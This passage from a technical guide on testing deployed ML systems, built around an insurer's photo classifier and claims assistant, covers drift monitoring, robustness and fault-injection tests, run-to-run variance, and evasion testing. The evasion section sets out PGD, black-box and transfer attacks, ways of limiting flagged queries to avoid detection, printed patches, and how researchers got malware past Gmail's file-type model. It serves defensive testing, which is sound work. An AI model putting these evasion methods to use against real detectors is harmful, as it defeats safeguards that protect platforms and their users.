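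Both methods examine one variable at a time, and would miss a change in how variables combine. Perhaps dark photos and old cars are as common as before, but the dark photos now mostly show old cars. Training a classifier to tell old data from new can reveal this:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new claims and mark each one "old" or "new".
2. Train a classifier on half of them to guess the mark.
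3. Count its correct guesses on the other half.

If nothing has changed, the classifier should tell old claims from new ones correctly about half the time. If it gets 560 of 1,000 claims right, that is nearly four standard errors above chance. The variables it relies on most also suggest where the change lies. The insurer has to remove dates, claim numbers and app versions first, because these would let the classifier tell the claims apart even if nothing important had changed.

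### Estimating accuracy before labels arrive

None of these statistics measures accuracy. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the classifier's confidence scores. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, and neural networks are often overconfident, which makes the estimate too high. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026) add that classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can therefore worsen calibration for some of them. Their tool corrects each class separately and reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

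Average thresholded confidence, a method that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, depends less on the exact scores:

1. Measure accuracy on photos with known answers. Suppose it is 92%.
2. Find the confidence level that 92% of those photos exceed. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. Count how many new photos exceed 0.70. If 87% do, the estimated accuracy is 87%.

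In their tests on images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Confidence-based performance estimation can also estimate precision and recall. If the classifier labels a photo as a total loss with 80% confidence, the method counts 0.8 of a correct total-loss label and 0.2 of a false one, then adds up these fractions over all photos. The method requires these confidence scores to stay calibrated. Solozobov warns that concept drift destroys this calibration, and that the method then usually overestimates performance.

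All of these estimates assume that P(y|x) has not changed. If repair prices rise while the photos look the same, the confidence scores and the estimated accuracy stay the same, no matter how many of the classifier's labels are now wrong. Even under covariate shift, the estimates can fail if the classifier assigns high confidence to wrong labels for a new kind of photo.

Label-shift correction starts from the assumption that each class looks the same as before, which means that recall and the false positive rate also stay the same. In the accuracy test above, the classifier had a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 2.1%, and labelled 4% of photos as total losses. Suppose it now labels 10% of them that way. The true share of total losses, s, must satisfy

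10% = 67% × s + 2.1% × (1 − s)

This gives s ≈ 12%. Precision would have risen from 50% to 82%, while overall accuracy would have fallen from 97% to 94%.

The same 10% could have another cause. Perhaps the classifier now receives more of the ambiguous photos that it has always labelled as total losses, correctly only about half the time. This would be covariate shift, and precision would still be 50%. Of 1,000 total-loss labels a month, about 500 would be right, compared with about 820 under the other explanation. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, because the unlabelled data do not determine P(y|x). The insurer needs some labels to find out which assumption holds, and the random 2% of photos that it already sends to assessors would provide 200 a month.

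### Reproducing a shift seen in production

A shift in the records can also come from the software that produces them. If the share of claims with no repair estimate jumps from 5% to 30%, claimants may have stopped sending estimates, or a broken database link may be losing them. The records look the same in both cases, but the effect on accuracy may differ, and only the broken link needs a software fix.

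Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much it matters whether a shift comes from real changes in behaviour or from faulty data. They used a model that predicted which customers of a music streaming service would cancel. When they simulated a real change in customers' behaviour, they could estimate the model's F1 score to within 0.01 on average by giving more weight to old, labelled customers who resembled the new ones. When they simulated a broken link that set half of the customers' activity to zero, the same method was off by 0.16, whereas assuming no change would have been off by only 0.09. The method failed because most customers with false zeros in their records were still active, but it estimated their results from old customers who were truly inactive.

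Their method first reproduces the fault in labelled data, for example by deleting the same share of entries and filling the gaps as the live software does. It then weights those cases to match the current mix of customers, runs the model on them, and scores its predictions against the known answers. In tests with missing data on twelve public datasets, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for weighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change.

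The method can also estimate which repair would help most. In a simulated twelve-week case, correcting a changed payment code would have helped more than repairing a broken link, which affected many customers but would have helped little if repaired. The method failed to predict a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues added the faults to real datasets themselves, so it is unclear how well engineers could identify and copy faults in a live system.

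### Continuous monitoring

Continuous monitoring involves repeated testing, which increases the chance of a false alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that repeated tests without a correction had a false-alarm rate far above the intended 5%, while methods based on cumulative sums stayed close to it.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that are too small to be convincing individually. Suppose assessors check 50 random photos a week and normally find four errors. Each week, the insurer adds that week's errors to a running total, subtracts five, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If assessors find 4, 6, 8, 7 and 9 errors over five weeks, the total goes 0, 1, 4, 6, 10. With an alarm level of eight, the alarm sounds in the fifth week. The insurer can choose the alarm level by simulating many years without drift and counting the false alarms.

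CUSUM designs traditionally control the average time until a false alarm, so a false alarm is certain to happen at some point. Conformal martingales instead limit the chance of ever raising one. They use the same betting principle as the adaptive audits described earlier:

1. Collect reference scores from a period without known problems, for example the classifier's uncertainty about each photo.
2. For each new photo, calculate p, the share of reference scores at or below the new one. If nothing has changed, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
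3. Before seeing the photo, choose a stake between −2 and 2. Then multiply the current wealth, which starts at €1, by 1 + stake × (p − 0.5).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches €20, for a false-alarm limit of 5%, or €100 for a limit of 1%.

With a stake of 1, a photo with p = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one with p = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. Nine photos in a row with p = 0.9 would turn €1 into about €21.

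In the original version, each new score joins the reference set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that this weakens the evidence after a shift, because the shifted scores gradually make later ones look normal. A fixed reference set avoids this problem but is only a sample, and its random errors could make a bet profitable without any drift. Some methods therefore apply a small penalty to every bet. Over a long period without drift, these penalties can use up much of the wealth, so the monitor reacts slowly when a shift comes.

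In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) solve this by dividing the starting wealth among many bettors. Each holds cash until a different starting time, so a bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. In a test with 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones, their method typically needed 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, while an earlier fixed-reference method needed 245. Liu and colleagues also prove that any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must, in general, take longer to detect a shift that comes later, although the delay need only grow logarithmically.

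The strict limit would suit an alarm that stops automatic payments, since each false alarm is expensive. A CUSUM would be good enough for an alarm that only prompts someone to check a chart. Either monitor will flag winter data as drift if its reference data come from summer, so the insurer should collect reference data across seasons and times of day.

### Testing the monitor

Few developers have shown that their monitors work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live production. Only two of the 94 sources covered monitoring for concept drift. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde,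 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found few that followed a system in production over a long period.

The insurer can test its own monitor by replaying old claims through the staging copy and introducing changes at known times.

| Change introduced | Effect on accuracy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed photos rise from 20% to 40% | Falls from 91.2% to 88.4% | Alarm from photo quality or confidence scores |
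| Total losses rise from 3% to 12% | Falls by about three points in the total-loss example | Alarm from the share of photos labelled as total losses |
| The correct answer changes for 5% of photos, as if repair prices had risen | Falls by up to five points | No alarm from the inputs; alarm from the photos that assessors check |
| More silver cars, which the classifier handles equally well | None | No alarm |

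The insurer should also replay many periods without added changes, using some to set the alarm level and the rest to measure the false-alarm rate. For the changed periods, it should record how often the monitor raises an alarm after the change begins and how many claims pass before the alarm. If the monitor catches 19 of 20 changes, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is still wide, at 76% to 99%.

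In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor, which compared a classifier's latest scores with a fixed reference. The 800 runs covered four classifiers that screen text for harmful content and five kinds of shift. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching run without a change. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, with an average delay of about 40 texts when the window was 100 scores. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on more varied traffic, unless Leong first recalibrated the alarm level on such traffic. Most of the shifted texts were harmful and the reference texts were harmless, so the changes were probably easier to detect than gradual drift in ordinary use. The test did not measure any loss of accuracy.

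Simulated drift can also help in choosing a statistic. Nirujan and colleagues describe Augur, a framework that introduces controlled drift during development and compares several drift measures with the resulting change in performance. Some measures gave an earlier warning, while others gave steadier evidence of a lasting decline. Two of the practitioners Shome and colleagues interviewed test their models before release on data that shift week by week. Another gets an alert when the share of claims approved automatically falls, which may indicate more fraud. The insurer could easily copy that alert because it already records every approval.

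### Feedback loops

The feedback loops that Article 15 requires some providers to limit can also cause drift in the training data. Suppose the insurer adds every payment to the archive of past cases and regularly retrains the assistant on that archive. If the assistant proposes payments that are 5% too low and nobody corrects them, the low payments become examples for the next version. An accuracy test that uses the archive as ground truth would not reveal the problem, because it would compare the assistant's proposals with its earlier ones. The score might rise as more of the archive comes from the assistant.

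To break the loop, the insurer needs data that the system has not influenced. One practitioner interviewed by Shome and colleagues marks the part of the company's internet traffic that no model has handled and retrains only on that part. The insurer could send a random 2% of claims to handlers who decide the payment without seeing the assistant's proposal. This would take staff time, but it would provide uninfluenced data for training and testing. Claims where handlers approved the assistant's proposal are less suitable, because a handler who sees a proposal of €1,500 may accept it when they would have chosen €1,600 on their own.

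The insurer can also test for a feedback loop before it does damage. In the staging copy, the insurer can retrain the assistant on the assistant's own proposals for several rounds and score each version on the same set of claims that handlers decided independently. It should also retrain a second copy on independent decisions only. If the first copy gets worse with each round and the second does not, the loop is the likely cause. The data-poisoning checks cover feedback that someone corrupts on purpose.

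### Drift in language-model systems

The assistant reads free text, which has no fixed list of variables to compare. The insurer can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can train a classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones, or use a kernel two-sample test like those for endpoint changes. The embedding model has to stay the same, because a new version would give the same text different numbers.

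Embeddings are sensitive but hard to interpret, and their length can cause problems. When Leong tried to weight old texts to resemble new ones, a simple classifier separated the two sets perfectly for three of the four systems, so every old text got the same minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers helped, but Leong checked this on only one kind of shift.

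Topic shares are easier to understand. The insurer can sort chat questions into fixed topics, such as repair times, excesses and disputes over cover, and calculate the population stability index on their shares. An "other" category will show when claimants begin to ask about something new.

The insurer still needs to grade a random sample of answers, preferably by topic, to find out whether they have become worse. Suppose 90% of last month's questions were simple and 10% were about disputes, and the assistant answered 95% of the simple ones and 75% of the disputes correctly, for an overall accuracy of 93%. If disputes rise to 30% of questions, accuracy falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89%, even though the assistant is as accurate as before on each topic. If accuracy in the new graded sample is 85%, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the answers themselves have also become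 worse.

Naveed and colleagues recommend assessing the archive search separately from the generated answer, because a poor answer may come from irrelevant search results or from misuse of good ones. If another language model does the grading, the insurer should also have it regrade a fixed set of old conversations each month. A change in those scores would mean the grader has drifted.

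## Robustness to faults and ordinary variation

Robustness testing deliberately changes a system's operating conditions by a known amount and checks whether the system still behaves acceptably, whereas drift monitoring looks for changes that happen on their own. The test changes imitate problems that arise in normal use, such as blurred photos and slow servers, rather than attacks.

"The claims system is robust" is too vague to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an assessment must specify the system or component, the condition, the behaviour and the acceptance criterion. For example, the insurer might claim that classifier 3.2 labels at least 90% of photos correctly after JPEG compression to quality 30.

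Robustness to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and reworded each instruction five ways. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy under the faults and format changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

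### Changing the inputs

The tester takes cases with known answers and alters one thing at a time, in steps.

| Input change | Rising severity (invented levels) |
|---|---|
| Noise, blur or compression in photos | JPEG quality 70, 30, 10 |
| Missing fields on the claim form | One, two or four empty fields |
| Typing errors | 1%, 3% or 10% of characters wrong |
| Paraphrase | Synonyms; reordered sentences; a full rewrite with irrelevant details |
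| Long documents | The decisive line on page 2, 20 or 100 |
| Other languages | One translated letter; a fully translated file; two languages mixed in one letter |

People should check a sample of the altered cases, because a strong alteration can change the right answer. If blur completely hides the damage in a photo, for example, the system should pass the photo to an assessor, and a lucky guess should not count as a success. Testers could also mistake a bad translation for a failure of the assistant.

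Suppose the classifier labels 940 of 1,000 unaltered photos correctly, then 930 of the same photos at quality 70, 884 at quality 30 and 800 at quality 10. Dividing each of the last three results by 940 shows that it retains 99%, 94% and 85% of its original accuracy. The claim above fails because accuracy at quality 30 is 88.4%, which is below 90%. The tester should report the plain accuracies too, since a poor classifier that falls from 50% to 49% still retains 98% of its accuracy.

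*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with two sources of noise: users who were vague, contradictory or off-topic, and tools that failed or returned incomplete or wrong data. On customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without noise, 0.72 with noisy users and 0.61 with noisy tools. The researchers tuned the noise to disrupt a strong reference model while keeping the tasks solvable, so ordinary users and tools would probably lower scores less.

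### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs no ground truth. It checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the right relation to each other, so the insurer can use any recent claim, even one with no known correct payment. Two relations for the assistant are:

- Rewording the accident description without changing a fact should leave the proposed payment unchanged.
- Raising the policy's excess (the part of the damage that the claimant pays) by €100 should lower the proposed payment by exactly €100, as long as the payment stays above zero.

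If the assistant proposes a payout of €1,400, and then €1,380 after the excess rises by €100, at least one proposal is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an assistant that read every repair estimate as 10% lower than it was could satisfy both relations and still underpay every claimant.

Consistency is the share of cases in which all equivalent inputs lead to the same result. If the insurer writes four rewordings of each of 200 claims, and all five versions produce the same payment for 170 of them, consistency is 85%. The insurer should also send the original version five times, because some disagreement would occur even without rewording. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model GPT-4o mini produced distinct texts in about 24% of identical runs at temperature zero and 57% when the input changed slightly. Different texts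 can contain the same answer, so the insurer should compare payments and ignore phrasing.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested how well agents, meaning language models that act through tools, handle changes to their instructions. It compared end states, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, and ignored the steps the agent took. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and 88.1% of runs with paraphrases, distracting details and mid-task corrections. Each figure comes from 160 runs covering only 20 tasks, and half of those runs also had tool faults, so the true effect of these changes could be quite different.

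### Injecting faults into the system

In a fault-injection test, the tester makes part of the staging copy fail. The insurer could delay the repair-price feed by 30 seconds, switch off the archive search, load last year's archive index, corrupt the format of a tool's reply, or cut off the end of a long claim file. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that changes one tool response and holds the others constant. Any difference from the normal run then comes from the fault or from the model's randomness, which the tester can measure by repeating the runs.

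The fault rate needs a clear unit. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its rate to each tool step, so longer tasks have more faults. At 20% per step, a one-step claim has a 20% chance of at least one fault, while a five-step claim has a 67% chance.

Tool failures do more damage when they produce no error message. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks with simulated tools and ran each one without a fault and with four kinds of fault. The table shows the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

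| Tool failure | Standard prompt | Prompt that warns of tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| Error message on the first call only | 49% | 76% |
| Error message on every call | 27% | 40% |
| Plausible but wrong output on the first call only | 6% | 28% |
| Plausible but wrong output on every call | 6% | 25% |

Stopping properly counted as success when the model had no working way left to complete the task. A warning in the prompt is easy to add and helped considerably, but silent errors still caused the model to fail in about three-quarters of tasks. The insurer could catch some of these errors with ordinary code, for example by rejecting a negative repair price.

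A tool can also report success when it has saved nothing. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. An agent that overlooks evidence needs a different fix from one that acts before checking, so the tester should record when the evidence appeared.

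The opposite error occurs when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. If the assistant tries again, it may pay twice. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted and replayed tool actions and counted their effects in the receiving system's records. Simple set-ups repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while a set-up with full safeguards repeated none. One safeguard gives each action a fixed identifier so the receiving system can ignore a repeat.

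This prevents double payments but does not reveal whether the original payment went through. When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system after a crash, all 100 cases in which the crash followed the action stayed unresolved. The set-up with full safeguards also handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, so the insurer might reserve the full safeguards for payments.

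### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

As the endpoint tests showed, identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the variation in a model's outputs for the same prompt to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

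The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. A customer who rents a model cannot make this change. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero.

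Small differences can grow when a model works in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 500 programming tasks ten times in each of 12 set-ups. Each set-up's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one task, two runs matched for 93 tokens before one continued with "search" and the other with "check". They then looked in different places, and only one fixed the bug.

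Setting the temperature to zero only for the test can also mislead. Doing so lowered one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. The insurer should test with the settings it uses in production.

### Success over repeated runs

Three measures summarise repeated runs. The mean success rate describes a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a case has c successes in n runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives these estimates:

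pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The tester must restore the system's starting state before each run so that one run cannot affect the next.

Suppose the insurer runs its assistant five times on each of four claim files.

| File | Successes in 5 runs | At least one of 3 succeeds | All 3 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
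| A | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| D | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 75% | 90% | 60% |

The insurer could not have calculated the last two averages from the 75% alone. If every file had a 75% chance of success, all three runs would succeed only 42% of the time.

Pass@k is useful when something can recognise the right answer among several attempts, as a test suite can for code. The assistant has no such check on its payments, so the mean and pass^k matter more. The three measures can differ widely. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

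Pass^k is also unreliable on small test sets. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests models on Chinese chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.9% of 119 positions in all three attempts. In random subsets of ten positions, this score was zero about half the time.

#### How many repeats a test needs

As with accuracy tests, repeats cannot replace new cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between runs from the differences between cases. For M cases with N runs each,

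variance of the mean = (variance between cases + average variance within a case ÷ N) ÷ M

Suppose the assistant always succeeds on 80% of claim files and succeeds 35% of the time on the rest, so its mean success rate is 87%. The variance between files is 0.0676, and the average variance within a file is 0.0455.

| Test | Total runs | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 files, once each | 200 | ±4.7 |
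| 200 files, five times each | 1,000 | ±3.8 |
| 200 files, unlimited repeats | Unlimited | ±3.6 |
| 1,000 files, once each | 1,000 | ±2.1 |

Testing new files is therefore a better use of effort than repeating runs when the insurer wants to estimate accuracy on claims in general. Repeats matter more when the insurer compares two versions of the assistant on the same fixed files. In this example, the score on the 200 files has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, each version needs nine runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference, at 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

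By this standard, some published differences are hard to interpret. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, reported in *How to prevent AI inference stack silent failures* (2026) that upgrading one of two serving components lowered tool-use accuracy from 44.8% to 43.6%, while upgrading both raised it to 51.4%. The drop could be noise, though the larger rise is less likely to be.

Finding an occasional failure takes even more repeats. If the assistant fails on a particular file 10% of the time, the insurer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

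### Testing the fallback

No system can give a correct answer under every fault, so the test should also check whether the system stops, warns someone or hands over to a person when it should.

| Injected fault | Acceptable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Archive search times out | Retry once, then send the claim to a handler | Invent similar past cases |
| Archive index is a year old | Warn staff and stop automatic payments | Propose payments at last year's prices |
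| Repair-price tool returns malformed data | Reject the data and use a backup source or a handler | Guess the missing price |
| System cuts off part of a long claim file | Report the missing pages and hand over | Decide as if the file were complete |
| Payment confirmation is lost | Check the bank record before trying again | Pay twice, or assume that the payment succeeded |

The tester should also include normal claims, because a system that hands over every claim would pass all of these tests. Suppose the system fails to hand over 8 of 100 claims with serious faults and unnecessarily hands over 15 of 100 normal claims. The insurer has to weigh the harm of the missed handovers against the cost of staff time for the unnecessary ones.

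The model's own confidence is a weak trigger for a handover. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each task. Average confidence matched average accuracy more closely in recent models than in earlier ones, but on the general-assistant tasks the ratings were not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. Time limits, format checks and the €2,000 payment limit don't depend on the model's judgement, and the insurer can test each of them directly.

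The test should include the people who receive the claims. If the language model goes offline, about 330 claims a day will need a handler. A drill can show whether the alert reaches someone, whether the handler sees what went wrong, and how quickly the queue grows.

### Formal verification and ISO/IEC 24029

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region, whereas a test on 1,000 blurred photos covers only those photos. For example, a verifier might let every pixel of a photo vary by up to two brightness levels and calculate the range of scores that each damage class could receive. If the lowest possible score for "minor damage" is above the highest for every other class, no change within those limits can alter the label. If the ranges overlap, an approximate method may not be able to determine whether the label could change.

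The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Neither part sets a pass mark for a claims system.

Verification takes a lot of computation, and the amount can rise steeply with the size of the network and the input region. It is most practical for small networks and small, precisely defined changes. The insurer might verify its classifier against slight brightness changes to selected photos, but it could not verify the rented language model because it cannot see the model's parameters. Even with access, it would struggle to define mathematically every paraphrase that keeps a letter's meaning. Owotogbe and colleagues also mention statistical verification, which estimates the probability that a property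 holds and so gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

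## Evasion tests

An evasion test of the claims system searches for altered photos that the classifier gets wrong, such as a retouched photo of a scratched door that it labels as serious damage. Separate prompt-injection tests cover instructions aimed at the language-model assistant.

### The worst permitted change

Testers treat evasion as an optimisation problem:

find the permitted change δ that maximises loss(f(x + δ), y)

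Here x is the photo, y is its correct class and f is the classifier. The loss rises as the classifier gives the correct class less probability. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) solved an early form of this problem with gradient descent, which improves a solution in many small steps. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class, such as "serious damage", the search minimises the loss for that class.

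The result of an evasion test depends on which changes the tester permits. Image researchers usually limit the numerical size of the changes. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, often at 8 of the 255 brightness levels. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. A small limit keeps the correct answer the same, because a scratch still looks like a scratch if no pixel value moves by more than 8 levels. But real attackers can make any change that serves their purpose.

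| Input | Realistic permitted change | Why numerical distance misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | Any edit after which an assessor would still see the same damage | A new camera angle changes almost every pixel |
| Tabular record | Changes to fields the attacker controls, with totals and dates still consistent | Making the car one year newer is a small change, but impossible if the insurer checks the registration |
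| Text | Rewording that keeps the meaning | Adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning |
| Software file | Any edit after which the program still runs and does the same thing | An attacker can rewrite thousands of bytes that the program never uses |

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, adds that a change to a measured feature of a file counts only if someone can build a real file with the changed feature.

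### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box method for images:

1. Start at a random point within the limit around the original photo.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value one small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the limit or the range from 0 to 255. This is the projection.
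5. Repeat, keep the most damaging version, and then try other starting points.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with a testing toolkit, limits the change in each pixel value to 8 levels, using steps of 2 and 100 repetitions. A value of 120 can then end anywhere from 112 to 128.

Such small changes work because a photo has so many values. A colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose moving any one of them by one level shifts the classifier's score by 0.0001. Moving every value 8 levels, each in the direction that harms the classifier, would then shift the score by about 120. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. A classifier that copes well with random noise may therefore still be easy to evade.

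### Searching without the model's internals

If the system returns confidence scores, a black-box tester can run a score-based attack by altering the input slightly, seeing how the score changes, and estimating the gradient from many such trials.

A decision-based attack needs only the final label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) describe the usual pattern in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. The attacker starts with an image that already gets the wanted label, such as a photo of serious damage, and blends it towards the photo of the scratched door to find the point where the label changes. The attacker then tries other directions and keeps those that bring the image closer to the photo of the door. The first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries, and later ones need 10 to 1,000 times fewer.

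In a transfer attack, the tester finds adversarial examples on a substitute model and sends only the finished ones to the real system. The insurer's classifier started from a public image network, which attackers can use as the substitute. An attacker could also train a substitute on the system's outputs. The model-extraction checks cover this method.

### Queries and flagged queries

A real attacker pays for being noticed. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the system classifies it as the thing it is meant to catch, and define the cost of an attack as

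cost = total queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged

Researchers attacked a commercial detector of sexual images in two ways. An ordinary search needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A stealthier search, which approached the decision boundary from the accepted side in small steps, needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, the ordinary search would use up about 25 accounts and the stealthier one about 12.

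Unflagged queries can also use up an attacker's resources. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the example of an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. On a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up ten accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. Their method weights the two kinds of query by how much each uses up and adjusts the search to the ratio, which reduced the weighted total by up to 40% in some settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

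In the claims system, a flagged query might be a photo that goes to an assessor. A claimant who files three claims a year with four photos each makes 12 queries a year, so a search of 311 queries would take about 26 years. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security group, estimates that evasion without knowledge of the model takes thousands of queries, a small printed or pasted patch takes tens, and a transfer attack takes none. It also warns that attackers can use several accounts to get around a rate limit. The test record should therefore give total queries, flagged queries and accounts used.

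### Changes that survive a camera

If the insurer's app accepts only photos taken on the spot, an attacker can't edit the file and has to change what the camera sees, for example with a printed sticker. The pattern on the sticker will look different in each photo depending on the angle, distance, focus and lighting. To find a pattern that still fools the model, the tester maximises the average loss over many random versions of the photo that simulate these changes, for example by rotating, darkening or blurring it. The tester then prints the pattern and photographs it under different conditions, because the simulation may leave out something that matters.

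*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used random variations of this kind. Its printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving.

### Attacking the whole chain at once

Each part of the deployed configuration can make an attack harder or easier.

| Part of the system | Effect on evasion |
|---|---|
| Resizing and compression | May erase a fine pattern, unless the attacker includes them in the search |
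| Confidence threshold | The wrong label needs a score of at least 0.85, or an assessor sees the photo |
| Several classifiers voting | One change has to fool most of them |
| Rate limit | Slows a search but does not stop a transfer attack |
| Human review above €2,000 | A false total loss would probably reach a handler, but a false "serious damage" worth €1,900 would not |

Because of the payment limit, the most useful test measures how often an altered photo leads to an automatic payment that is too high but within €2,000.

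Testing the parts of a system separately does not show how often an attack gets past all of them. Suppose an insurer tries 100 altered photos on its classifier and on a separate detector of edited images. The classifier resists 90 and the detector catches 80. Multiplying the miss rates, 10% × 20%, suggests that two photos would get past both. But if the ten that fool the classifier are all among the 20 that the detector misses, ten get through. An attacker who searches for photos that fool both parts together may find many more. Neither part's catch rate measures this, so the tester has to run that search against the complete system and score its final outcome.

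#### Gmail's malware filter

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Gmail with Google's permission. Gmail first looks for signs of known malware. A model called Magika then helps identify each attachment's file type, so that a scanner specialised in that type can examine it. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

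Magika was public, and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on it. It also read only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the start, middle and end, so an attacker knew exactly where to make changes. The researchers altered files in seven formats without breaking them. Changing 13 bytes was enough to evade Magika in 90% of cases.

That figure describes one component. For the whole chain, the researchers showed only that a single malicious PDF could get through, which is not enough to estimate a success rate. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and removed its ".pdf" ending because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. They also had to fool older tools that identify file types.

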